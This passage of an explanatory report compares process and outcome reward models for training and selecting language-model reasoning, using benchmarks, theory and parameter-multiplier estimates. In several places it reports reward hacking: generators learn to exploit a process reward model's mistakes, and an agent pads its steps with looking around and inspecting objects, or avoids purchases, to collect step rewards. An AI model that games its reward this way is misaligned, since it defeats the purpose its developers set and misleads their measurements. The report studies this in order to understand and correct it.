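| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM did best on every exam, and its overall lead over the ORM was larger than on MATH. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, which suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to its training problems. There were few questions, though, and the PRM's lead over the ORM on the AMC was three or four questions.

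### Outside mathematics

Chemistry and physics exams still consist largely of calculation, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared verifiers across 14 subjects, including law and health, using the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. They trained four kinds of verifier from the same starting models: an ordinary ORM and PRM, which output a score directly, and a "generative" version of each, which writes a critique before giving a verdict.

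In mathematics, with human labels from PRM800K, their results agreed with those of Lightman and colleagues. The ordinary PRM chose better solutions than the ordinary ORM, and the smallest ORM, with 1.5B parameters, did worse than majority voting. Across the 14 subjects, however, the ordinary PRM and ORM did about equally well, and the generative PRM fell behind. The generative ORM did best overall, but took over 100 times as long as the ordinary verifiers to check each solution.

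Label quality is part of the explanation. Human experts are expensive in fields such as law and medicine, so a 70B language model labelled the steps for the 14 subjects, while the answer labels came from an answer key. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human step labels in the mathematics data, the ordinary PRM got much worse. Their multi-subject comparison is therefore between accurate answer labels and noisy step labels. Most developers face that choice outside mathematics, but the comparison doesn't show that accurate step labels would be useless there.

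Solution length also matters because a PRM's small errors compound over the steps. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit.

In their data, PRMs did get worse at judging long solutions. But the effect on choosing answers was clear only for the generative PRM, whose advantage over majority voting was smaller in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61). For the ordinary PRM, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). The generative PRM was also at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues trained it only on critiques that agreed with the step labels, and this filter removed most of the long solutions.

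They also argue that PRMs miss recoveries, in which a model makes a mistake but later corrects it and reaches the right answer. PRMs usually train on solutions labelled only up to the first mistake, so their training data has no examples of a later step repairing it. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the correct answer. PRMs did particularly badly at predicting that these answers were correct, and a 7B PRM did worse than a 1.5B one, while ORMs improved with size.

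This is a serious problem if the goal is to pick correct answers. But Lee and colleagues count all such solutions as recoveries, and many probably aren't. The face-mask solution, with its "2 days in a day", would count as a recovery, though a PRM would be right to reject it. An ORM can look better on this test because it overlooks errors that a doctor or lawyer would want to know about.

### Training the generator

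A PRM's errors tend to matter less when it only chooses among finished solutions, since the generator cannot adapt to it. The best-known case against PRMs comes from training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a 671B mixture-of-experts model by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without any feedback on its steps, it learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches.

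DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a "step" in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a generator trained against a PRM learns to exploit its mistakes, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs are good at ranking solutions and guiding searches, and said its own failure did not prove the method unworkable.

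R1 shows that a model can learn to reason very well without step feedback. It doesn't show how much step feedback would have added, and DeepSeek's discussion of PRMs contains no figures. In the previous section's more informative experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step rewards matched the accuracy of answer rewards with less training, but the model exploited the PRM unless the researchers also checked some final answers.

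DeepSeek's reasons are also weaker when there is no final answer to check, as with proofs, for which it later trained a model using feedback from a learned verifier. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend, as a rule of thumb, outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

Model size may matter as well. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning on answers failed to produce meaningful gains on the AIME with either a 7B model or a 16B mixture-of-experts model. Their solutions became repetitive as they got longer. The method worked with models of 32B, 230B and 671B parameters. If answer-only training needs a large model, step feedback could be especially valuable for small ones.

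But DeepSeek also found a counterexample in Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics. After about 10,000 updates with answer-only rewards, it clearly outperformed both GPT-4o and its standard instruction-trained version. A model's starting ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as its number of parameters.

### Can a learner work out the steps from the answers?

Step labels seem to contain far more information than a single verdict on the answer. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this advantage can be smaller than it looks. Suppose a learner sees many solutions, each with H steps, and knows only the total reward R for each one. It can look for a function r that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible, by minimizing

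sum over all solutions of (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>H</sub> − R)²

A shopper could work out the prices of individual groceries in the same way, given enough receipts that list the items but show only the total. This works because the same items appear in many different combinations. Jia and colleagues prove that the estimated rewards predict the average total reward of a new strategy with an error of at most roughly

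H<sup>3/2</sup> × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of solutions, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new strategy takes any given step in a given situation than the strategy that produced the data. With good coverage, a developer can convert answer labels into step rewards and then use any training method designed for them. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms that learn from answers.

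The theorem allows large practical differences. To keep the error constant, n has to grow with the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions. The claim that outcome supervision is no harder holds only up to such factors ("polynomial factors in horizon"), but a developer still has to collect the extra solutions.

Coverage is a bigger difficulty for language models. In a task with 20 steps and two options at each, where the situation depends only on the step number, C is 2 if the data come from random choices, even though any complete sequence of choices turns up only once in about a million attempts. But in written reasoning the situation is normally all the text so far, so each final step belongs to only one solution. C can then be as large as it would be if the learner had to see every complete solution, in which case the theorem guarantees little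 for either kind of feedback.

The theorem also assumes that the data already exist. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), by Fan Chen and three of the same researchers, studies a learner that has to explore for itself, as a language model does in reinforcement learning. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable coverage conditions. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With a reward after each step, the number grows only with the square of d. So in some cases step feedback has an advantage that no better algorithm can remove.

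Jia and colleagues prove that developers who derive step rewards from answers can safely reward a step's "advantage", which is how much better the step is than the model's average choice at that point. Rewarding the chance of success after the step, which Math-Shepherd's rollouts estimate, can lead to worse results. A poor step in an easy problem may still leave a high chance of success, so it would earn a high reward. This supports the remedy for padding described earlier, rewarding the change in score from one step to the next.

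### Long tasks that almost always fail

Supervising only the answer is least informative in long tasks, such as when an agent browses websites or operates software. *The Horizon Gap* describes outcome feedback as getting sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen. A problem in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows why. At each step, the learner chooses between a good and a bad action. More good actions make success more likely, but the learner finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. With 100 steps, correcting one action raises the chance of success by at most one percentage point, and detecting so small a change takes on the order of 10,000 attempts.

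The popular reinforcement-learning method GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, has an additional problem. It makes several attempts at each task and gives every step in attempt i the same credit:

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

If every attempt fails, every R<sub>i</sub> equals the average and the model learns nothing about the task. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (2026), Fan, Zheng and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model with eight attempts per task. In the first round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and on 14 of 16 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store.

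Their method, DM-PRM, gets step feedback from Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They ask it whether each step made progress, compare the probability p with the average μ for similar steps, and add the result to the credit from GRPO:

credit for a step = A<sub>i</sub> + w × (p − μ) / σ

The spread of the scores, σ, puts them on a common scale, and w sets their weight. Steps now receive different credit even when every attempt fails. In one failed attempt to heat a potato, opening the microwave scored high and actions that did nothing scored near zero.

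The table shows the trained model's success rates. GiGPO and GraphGPO are more elaborate methods that also train the model using only outcomes. They assign credit to individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
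| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GRPO with step feedback | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GraphGPO with step feedback | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

Adding step feedback to GRPO raised success by 13 to 29 percentage points. The model also learned faster, reaching 80% on ALFWorld after 70 rounds, while plain GRPO did not reach that in 150. But GraphGPO achieved most of this gain on ALFWorld, and exceeded it on WebShop, without any step feedback. Adding step feedback to GraphGPO raised success by only 2 to 5 more points. This is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' view that much of the apparent advantage of process supervision comes from comparing it with crude ways of learning from outcomes.

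The small model's success against larger ones also needs careful interpretation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with prompting alone, completed 60.3% of the ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms. The 1.5B model beat that score when trained with plain GRPO, without feedback on individual steps.

Poor step feedback can be worse than none. Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a simple rule that rewarded any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The model learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds it succeeded in 11% of familiar rooms, compared with 37% for plain GRPO and 72% with Jev's feedback.

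Even Jev's scores caused a problem on WebShop. The untrained model usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored lower than searches, and the model learned to browse and avoid buying. The researchers had to compare purchases only with other purchases and searches only with searches.

Using Jev cost under $20 per training run, and the finished 1.5B model works without it. Jev is a closed model, though, and Fan and colleagues don't know what data it was trained on. They also gave it the outcome of each attempt, so its scores combine feedback on the steps with information about the final result. Some of the gain may come from the trained model learning what a more capable model already knew. The experiments cover only two simulated environments and one size of trained model, so they don't show whether larger models would benefit as much.

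## How many parameters is a gain from supervision worth?

If step feedback raises accuracy by two points, a developer still can't tell whether it is worth paying for, because matching that gain might take a slightly larger model or one a hundred times larger. The parameter multiplier is how many times larger an otherwise equal model would have to be to show the same gain. The compute-equivalent gain is the same measure for training computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined it as a way to compare improvements on different tests.

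On one reading test with well-matched baselines, process supervision helped about as much as multiplying the parameter count by 1.3. Some published figures are closer to 30 times, but they mostly measure the benefit of having a verifier at all, or of training a model on the task.

### Reading a multiplier off a scaling curve

A scaling curve shows how accuracy rises with size among models that developers trained in the same way. The parameter multiplier comes from such a curve in four steps:

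1. Train models of several sizes without step supervision and measure their accuracy.
2. Fit a curve to the results. The simplest assumption is that every doubling in size adds the same number of points, which gives a straight line when size is on a logarithmic scale.
3. Train a model of size N with step supervision and measure its accuracy.
4. Find the size N′ at which the curve reaches that accuracy. The multiplier is N′ / N.

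If the line is straight, this reduces to

parameter multiplier = 2<sup>(points gained from supervision ÷ points gained per doubling)</sup>

For example, if supervision adds 3 points and doubling the model adds 6, supervision is worth 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.4 times the parameters.

The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C, where C is the compute used to train the improved model and C′ is the compute an ordinary model would need to match it. Davidson and colleagues specify that both models should be "compute-optimal", meaning that the developer has split compute between model size and training data in the best way. Their method calls for results at three or more scales before fitting a curve, though several of their estimates use only two. Where they don't fit a curve, they usually give a lower bound. If a small improved model beats a larger ordinary one, the gain is at least the larger model's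 training compute divided by the smaller model's.

A compute-equivalent gain can differ a lot from a parameter multiplier. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). If every model in a family sees the same amount of text, compute is proportional to size and the two measures are equal. But compute-optimal training increases the amount of text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of size. A compute-equivalent gain of 9 is then a parameter multiplier of 3.

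### A worked example

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results at two model sizes, with and without process supervision. Its method needs no human labels or separate verifier. The model first sees a question with its correct answer and writes several chains of reasoning that lead to that answer. The system keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable and uses it as the reference solution. It then splits each of the model's ordinary attempts into steps and scores each step by how much the reasoning so far raises the probability of the rest of the reference solution.

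These step scores only supplement rewards for correct answers. The model makes four attempts at each question, and the step scores count only if all four fail.

The table shows accuracy on DROP, a test whose questions about Wikipedia passages often require arithmetic or sorting. Outcome-based training here means training a model to imitate examples, then using reinforcement learning to reward answers that resemble the correct one.

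| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 50.52 | 62.77 | 12.25 |
| Outcome-based | 68.40 | 74.41 | 6.01 |
| With process supervision | 70.70 | 77.30 | 6.60 |

Zhong and colleagues emphasize that their process-supervised 1.5B model beats the untuned 3B model, 70.70 to 62.77, and take this as a sign that process supervision offers a benefit beyond scaling. But the 1.5B model with outcome-based training also beats the untuned 3B model, by more than five points, and the 3B model with outcome-based training beats the process-supervised 1.5B model by almost four.

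The choice of baseline therefore changes the multiplier considerably:

- **Over outcome-based training:** process supervision adds 2.30 points and doubling adds 6.01, so the multiplier is 2<sup>2.30/6.01</sup> ≈ 1.3.
- **Over the untuned model:** the whole training recipe adds 20.18 points and doubling adds 12.25, so the multiplier is 2<sup>20.18/12.25</sup> ≈ 3.1.

The 1.3 figure is the relevant one for a developer choosing between step feedback and a larger model, since either model could have the outcome-based training. Nearly nine-tenths of the 20-point gain was present before process supervision was added. Working backwards from the larger model gives a similar ratio, 1.35, because a model of about 2.2B parameters on the process-supervised line would match the 3B model with outcome-based training.

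Two sizes and one test are a weak basis for either multiplier. A straight line fits any two points, so the data can't show whether the relationship is linear. This matters less for the multiplier of 1.3, because 70.70 lies between the two outcome-trained scores and any steadily rising curve would put the multiplier between 1 and 2. The 3.1 depends on extending the line to an untuned model of about 4.7B parameters, which the researchers didn't test.

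The scores are also noisy. The test had 2,000 questions, and Zhong and colleagues used a single random seed for every run. If the two 1.5B scores were independent samples, the 95% range would be about −0.5 to 5 points for the gain and 0.9 to 1.8 for the multiplier. The sampling error is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but this calculation leaves out the variation between training runs.

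The process-supervised model also wrote longer answers during training, about 150 tokens compared with 60, so some of its advantage may come from reasoning at greater length. In a second test, on medical questions, process supervision raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 22.4% to 24.3%. The paper doesn't report 3B results for this test, so we can't convert that gain into parameters.

### Thirty times the parameters, without step labels

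*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, gives a much larger figure. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models (trained them further) on 7,500 of the GSM8K problems. They then had a 6B model write 100 solutions to each test problem and a 6B verifier pick one. This system did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175B model that wrote a single solution. Cobbe and colleagues described the benefit as roughly equal to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

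The verifier learned only from whether final answers were correct, which makes it an outcome reward model, although people sometimes have results like this in mind when they say that supervising reasoning beats scaling. It gave a score after every token, which worked better in the end than scoring only the finished solution. The researchers suspected that this pushed the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout. But each score was trained toward the same label, the correctness of the final answer.

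The thirtyfold figure also overstates the small system's advantage. The generator and verifier were separate models, so the system had 12B parameters in all and the ratio is closer to 15. Cobbe and colleagues found that the 175B model also improved with a verifier. With few training problems, however, using a verifier was no better than plain fine-tuning.

The 175B model was probably also weak for its size. All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, about 50 per parameter for the 6B model but fewer than two for the 175B model. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb for compute-optimal training that works out to about 24 tokens per parameter. A 175B model trained at that ratio would have been harder to match.

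Davidson and colleagues used the same experiment to estimate that verification helps as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. The models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the equivalent increase in model size is the same, apart from rounding. But verification adds computation when answering, since writing and checking 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much as writing one.

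### Where the figure of eight comes from

Davidson and colleagues also estimated that training the verifier on steps instead of outcomes helps as much as using about 8 times the training compute. This estimate is closer to the question because both sides of the comparison have a verifier. The data come from Lightman and colleagues, who tested small models and large ones pretrained with about 200 times more compute.

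The derivation is short. With outcome supervision, accuracy on MATH was about 52% for the small models and 72% for the large ones, so 200 times the compute bought 20 points. Process supervision raised the small models' accuracy by about 8 points. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the compute-equivalent gain is

200<sup>8/20</sup> ≈ 8

Like the P2S multiplier, this figure depends on a line through two points, and small changes in the gain change it a lot. A gain of 6 points would make it 5, and a gain of 10 points would make it 14. The large verifiers had a smaller gap of 5.8 points, which on the same line is worth a little under 5 times the compute.

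The verifiers at the two ends of the line differ in their training labels as well as in compute. For the small end, Davidson and colleagues used the better of two small outcome-supervised verifiers, which was trained on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions. The large outcome-supervised verifier was trained only on labels from checking final answers. With the better labels, it might have scored above 72%, which would make the line steeper and the estimate lower.

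The small models also got their step labels from the large PRM, which had used 200 times as much compute as they had. Those labels contributed to the small models' gain, which was equivalent to using 8 times their compute.

Davidson and colleagues warn against multiplying estimates like these, which would make a step-trained verifier worth 26 × 8 ≈ 200 times the compute. They suspect that returns diminish when several improvements target the same task, but they had too little data to check. The two figures here also come from different tests and different models. If the factor of 8 holds for a compute-optimal family, it corresponds to a parameter multiplier of about 3.

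### The same gain on a different task

The multiplier compares the gain from supervision with the gain from scaling, so it can be large because supervision works well or because scaling works badly. In the P2S experiment, a gain of 2.30 points was worth 1.3 times the parameters because doubling the model added about 6 points. If doubling had added only one point, the same gain would have been worth 4.9 times the parameters, and if it had added half a point, 24 times. Near the top of a test's score range, where larger models have stopped improving, there may be no model size that matches the gain, in which case the multiplier is undefined.

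Davidson and colleagues examined Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. Using a straight-line fit, they estimated that the fine-tuning improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 on GSM8K and by 1,700 on MATH. Adding majority voting raised these estimates to 6 and 1.2 million. They considered some of the estimates implausible and took them as a sign that the straight-line fit was wrong.

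Their estimates for chain-of-thought prompting vary in a similar way. Using PaLM's results on GSM8K, they estimated that prompting was worth about as much as a 9-fold increase in compute. With a later family of models and seven other tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, they got between 1.2 and 2. On an eighth test, of mathematical problems, prompting raised the 175B model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave 0.05, which would mean that prompting did great harm. The formula gave this result because the 175B model had scored below the 52B one, so the curve showed scores falling with scale.

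The value can change with model size too. Chain-of-thought prompting often helps large models more than small ones, so a figure from a 1.5B model may be too high or too low for a 150B model. Published figures are probably too high on average, because researchers choose which tests to report and are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model when their own method wins.

### Old baselines

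In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extended their scaling curve and estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K problems. Two years later, Math-Shepherd used step rewards to raise a version of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1%. On the 2021 curve, a model would need more than a million times as many parameters as Mistral-7B to match that final score. But most of the improvement over the curve came from better pretraining and training data, before the step rewards were applied.

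Researchers call this algorithmic progress: developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed by combining 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They modelled the score as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from three generations of Meta's Llama models, compared only within a generation so that the methods stayed the same. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

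At that rate, the gain that Davidson and colleagues estimate for process supervision equals about 14 months of general progress. A small model that is two years newer than a larger one starts with an advantage equal to 6 × 6 = 36 times the compute. If the small model has step feedback and matches a larger model that used 30 times more compute, the step feedback may have contributed nothing.

The rate is very uncertain. The central estimates from the three Llama generations were 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale, which they lacked the data to test. They left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, because the larger model's computation isn't counted in the distilled model's total. Many small models are distilled, and these may look even more efficient next to an old large model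 than the sixfold rate suggests.

Dividing a multiplier by six for every year of age difference between the models would be a poor correction, because part of the yearly progress comes from better training in reasoning, possibly including process supervision. The correction would therefore remove some of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Starting both models from the same generation, as Zhong and colleagues did, is much safer.

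More recent data from the leading companies show how much can change while pretraining stays the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. That is less than five times the common estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

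The same report compares pretraining loss with scores on a version of the capability index that Epoch AI built from Ho and colleagues' method:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a larger model, and it predicted text better than the other three. It still scored well below o1 and o3, which had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. (Its pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again.)

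These figures favor reasoning training over model size, at least for those years. They don't separate the effect of feedback on steps from that of rewards for correct answers, or either from the benefit of letting a model reason for longer. Any of the three could explain why a small reasoning model beats GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

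## Have small models trained on step-level feedback matched much larger ones?

Small models trained with step feedback have matched much larger ones on several tests of mathematics and medicine. But in the main published cases, the large model lacked the same specialized training, as many attempts at each problem, or both. Step feedback also contributed little to some of the most striking small models. VibeThinker-3B, which comes close in contest mathematics to models more than 200 times its size, learned mostly from whether its final answers were right.

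### Tree search in mathematics

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, trained two 7B models to solve problems together. One writes the steps and the other scores them, so the system has 14B parameters in all. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of partial solutions by repeating four operations:

1. The generator writes several candidates for the next step, each with Python code for the calculation. The system discards any candidate whose code fails to run.
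2. The search moves to the candidate s with the highest value of q(s)/N(s) + c × √(ln N<sub>parent</sub> / N(s)).
3. It continues in this way until it reaches a final answer.
4. Every step on the path gains a point if the answer is right and loses a point if it is wrong.

Here q(s) is the step's running score, N(s) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N<sub>parent</sub> is the same count for the step before it. The first term favors steps that have worked well so far, the second favors steps the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

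As with Math-Shepherd's rollouts, the step scores come from final answers, so no person has to judge a step. Guan and colleagues consider the scores too noisy to use as exact training targets, but reliable enough to separate good steps from bad ones. At each point in a solution, they take the two highest-scoring steps that led to a right answer and the two lowest-scoring steps that led to a wrong one. They then train the second model, which they call a process preference model, to minimize

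loss = −log σ(r<sub>good</sub> − r<sub>bad</sub>)

where r is the score the model gives a step and σ converts the difference into a probability. The model only has to learn which of two steps is better. Guan and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for four rounds on 747,000 problems, training stronger versions of both models each time.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The rStar-Math systems searched through 64 solutions per problem.

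| System | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rStar-Math, 7B generator | 90.0 | 53.3 | 65.6 | 50.5 |
| rStar-Math, 1.5B generator | 88.6 | 46.7 | 64.6 | 48.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.6 | 50.0 | 61.2 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 90.2 | 39.2 | 55.4 | 35.9 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 85.5 | 44.6 | – | 52.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 90.0 | 56.7 | 65.3 | 60.5 |

The 7B system beat o1-preview on MATH and the AIME, but it trailed o1-mini by ten points on Omni-MATH. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, so these results can't be used to calculate a parameter ratio. The AIME result is based on 15 problems, so the lead over o1-preview is little more than one problem.

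The rStar-Math system has about a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters and solved many more of the harder problems. But its 7B generator wrote 64 solutions per problem, while DeepSeek-V3 answered once. Because DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37B parameters per word, those 64 solutions take roughly as much computation as 12 from DeepSeek-V3, before counting the scorer. DeepSeek-V3 is also a general-purpose model, whereas the 7B generator started from a model specialized in mathematics.

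On MATH, the small system needed much less searching. It scored 89.4% with eight solutions per problem, close to DeepSeek-V3's 90.2%, and generating all eight took about as much computation as one and a half DeepSeek-V3 solutions. This comparison is much fairer, but many models score about 90% on MATH, so the result is weak evidence about which is better.

### Medical exams

Step labels are harder to get in medicine, where no program can run the reasoning to check it. Med-PRM, an 8B process reward model, learned from step judgments by a language model that had access to clinical guidelines and medical literature. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested it on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*.

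In the first test, Med-PRM, itself an 8B model, picked the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. This raised average accuracy to 70.0%, from 63.5% for a typical single solution. On the same questions, single solutions by GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 66.5%, and those by three 32B reasoning models averaged between 72.1% and 74.1%. The two 8B models together therefore did not quite match any of the 32B models, even with 16 attempts per question.

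Training on Med-PRM's scores, a method called PROSE, worked better. During training, the model writes 32 solutions to each question, and the reward for each solution is its lowest step score, or zero if it contains no readable answer. After training, the model answers without the verifier. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy for single solutions rose to 74.0%, about the same as QwQ-32B (74.1%) and GPT-4o-mini (74.4%) but below Gemini 2.0 Flash (80.1%).

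However, the 8B model had practiced on the test questions themselves. It never saw the correct answers, but none of the larger models had any such practice. Fan and colleagues also trained the model on one collection, MedQA with five options, and tested it on the other three:

| Test collection | Llama-3.1-8B before training | After training on a different collection | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
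| MedMCQA | 55.0% | 56.1% | 60.9% |
| DDXPlus | 65.7% | 72.3% | 76.1% |
| MedQA, four options | 63.4% | 72.8% | 82.5% |

Some of the improvement carried over, especially to the four-option version of MedQA. But the 8B model was now 4 to 10 points behind QwQ-32B on every collection, so its earlier match with that model depended on adapting to the test questions.

Comparing models from one family, all adapted to the test questions, gives a better estimate of how much the step rewards help. Fan and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, either with PROSE or by rewarding agreement with the most common answer. The table gives average accuracy when each system submits one answer after writing 16 solutions.

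| Qwen3 model | Trained to agree with the majority | Trained on step scores (PROSE) | Untrained, best selection with Med-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 56.1% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| 4B | 65.2% | 73.4% | 68.5% |
| 8B | 72.4% | 76.7% | 72.5% |

The 4B model trained on step scores beat the 8B model trained on majority answers. Doubling the model to 8B added 7.2 points and step scores added 8.2, so the parameter multiplier is 2<sup>8.2/7.2</sup>, or about 2.2. That is higher than the 1.3 calculated from P2S, but the baseline here is weaker because majority answers are a poor substitute for an answer key, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where unrelated mistakes often lead to the same wrong letter. Training on correct answers would probably have narrowed the gap.

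### Models of two billion parameters or fewer

Even smaller models can benefit from step-level feedback, though the evidence doesn't include a comparison with a much larger model. In *SAPO*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained generators of 0.5B, 1B and 2B parameters, each with a verifier of the same size.

SAPO reduces the computation needed to label steps with rollouts. Labelling every step of ten solutions to each of 10,000 problems, with eight steps per solution, means running rollouts from 800,000 steps. SAPO has the verifier score every step and looks for the largest drop from one step to the next, where the first error probably is. It then runs rollouts only from the steps on either side of the drop, and corrects the labels if the verifier was wrong. The corrected labels train the next verifier, whose scores decide which solutions the generator learns to prefer. This took a third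 to a half as much computation as labelling every step with rollouts.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after three rounds. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, rewards only correct answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | 34.2% | 22.1% | 39.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 46.2% | 26.5% | 44.7% |
| SAPO | 41.6% | 34.2% | 49.7% |

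SAPO did better than GRPO for the two larger models and worse for the smallest. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, it beat GRPO at all three sizes by 1.5 to 3.4 points.

Step feedback accounts for only a small part of these gains. When Chen and colleagues labelled steps by the final result alone but kept the rest of the method, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.6% to 39.7% for the 0.5B model and from 34.2% to 32.4% for the 1B model. Each drop is about 25 of 1,319 questions and could be partly chance. The choice of base model mattered much more. The 0.5B Qwen model beat the 1B Llama model under all three kinds of training.

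### Proofs graded by rubric

Proofs have no final answer to check, so training on them requires some judgment of the reasoning. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to write olympiad proofs in ordinary language. Gemini 3 Pro, a large Google model, wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem. One scheme gave one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it repeats. A 20B model then used the schemes to grade the small model's proofs during reinforcement learning.

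This case falls between outcome and process supervision. The marking scheme gives credit for intermediate results, but the model receives only a total score for the proof, not which steps lost points. Qu and colleagues call this an outcome reward and say they used no process rewards.

Before this training, the model learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, the 685B proof-writing model. The table shows the two stages separately. Scores on the two proof tests are percentages of the available marks, and scores on IMO-AnswerBench are percentages of correct answers.

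| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (starting point) | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After rubric-graded training (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with repeated refinement | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 34.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
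| DeepSeekMath-V2 (685B) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

On IMO-ProofBench, almost all the improvement from training came from imitating the larger model, and rubric grading added half a point. On the other two tests, rubric grading added 10 to 12 points. Part of this gain may come from the model finishing its answers more often. After the imitation stage, it tended to write at length until it reached its output limit, and reinforcement learning shortened its output.

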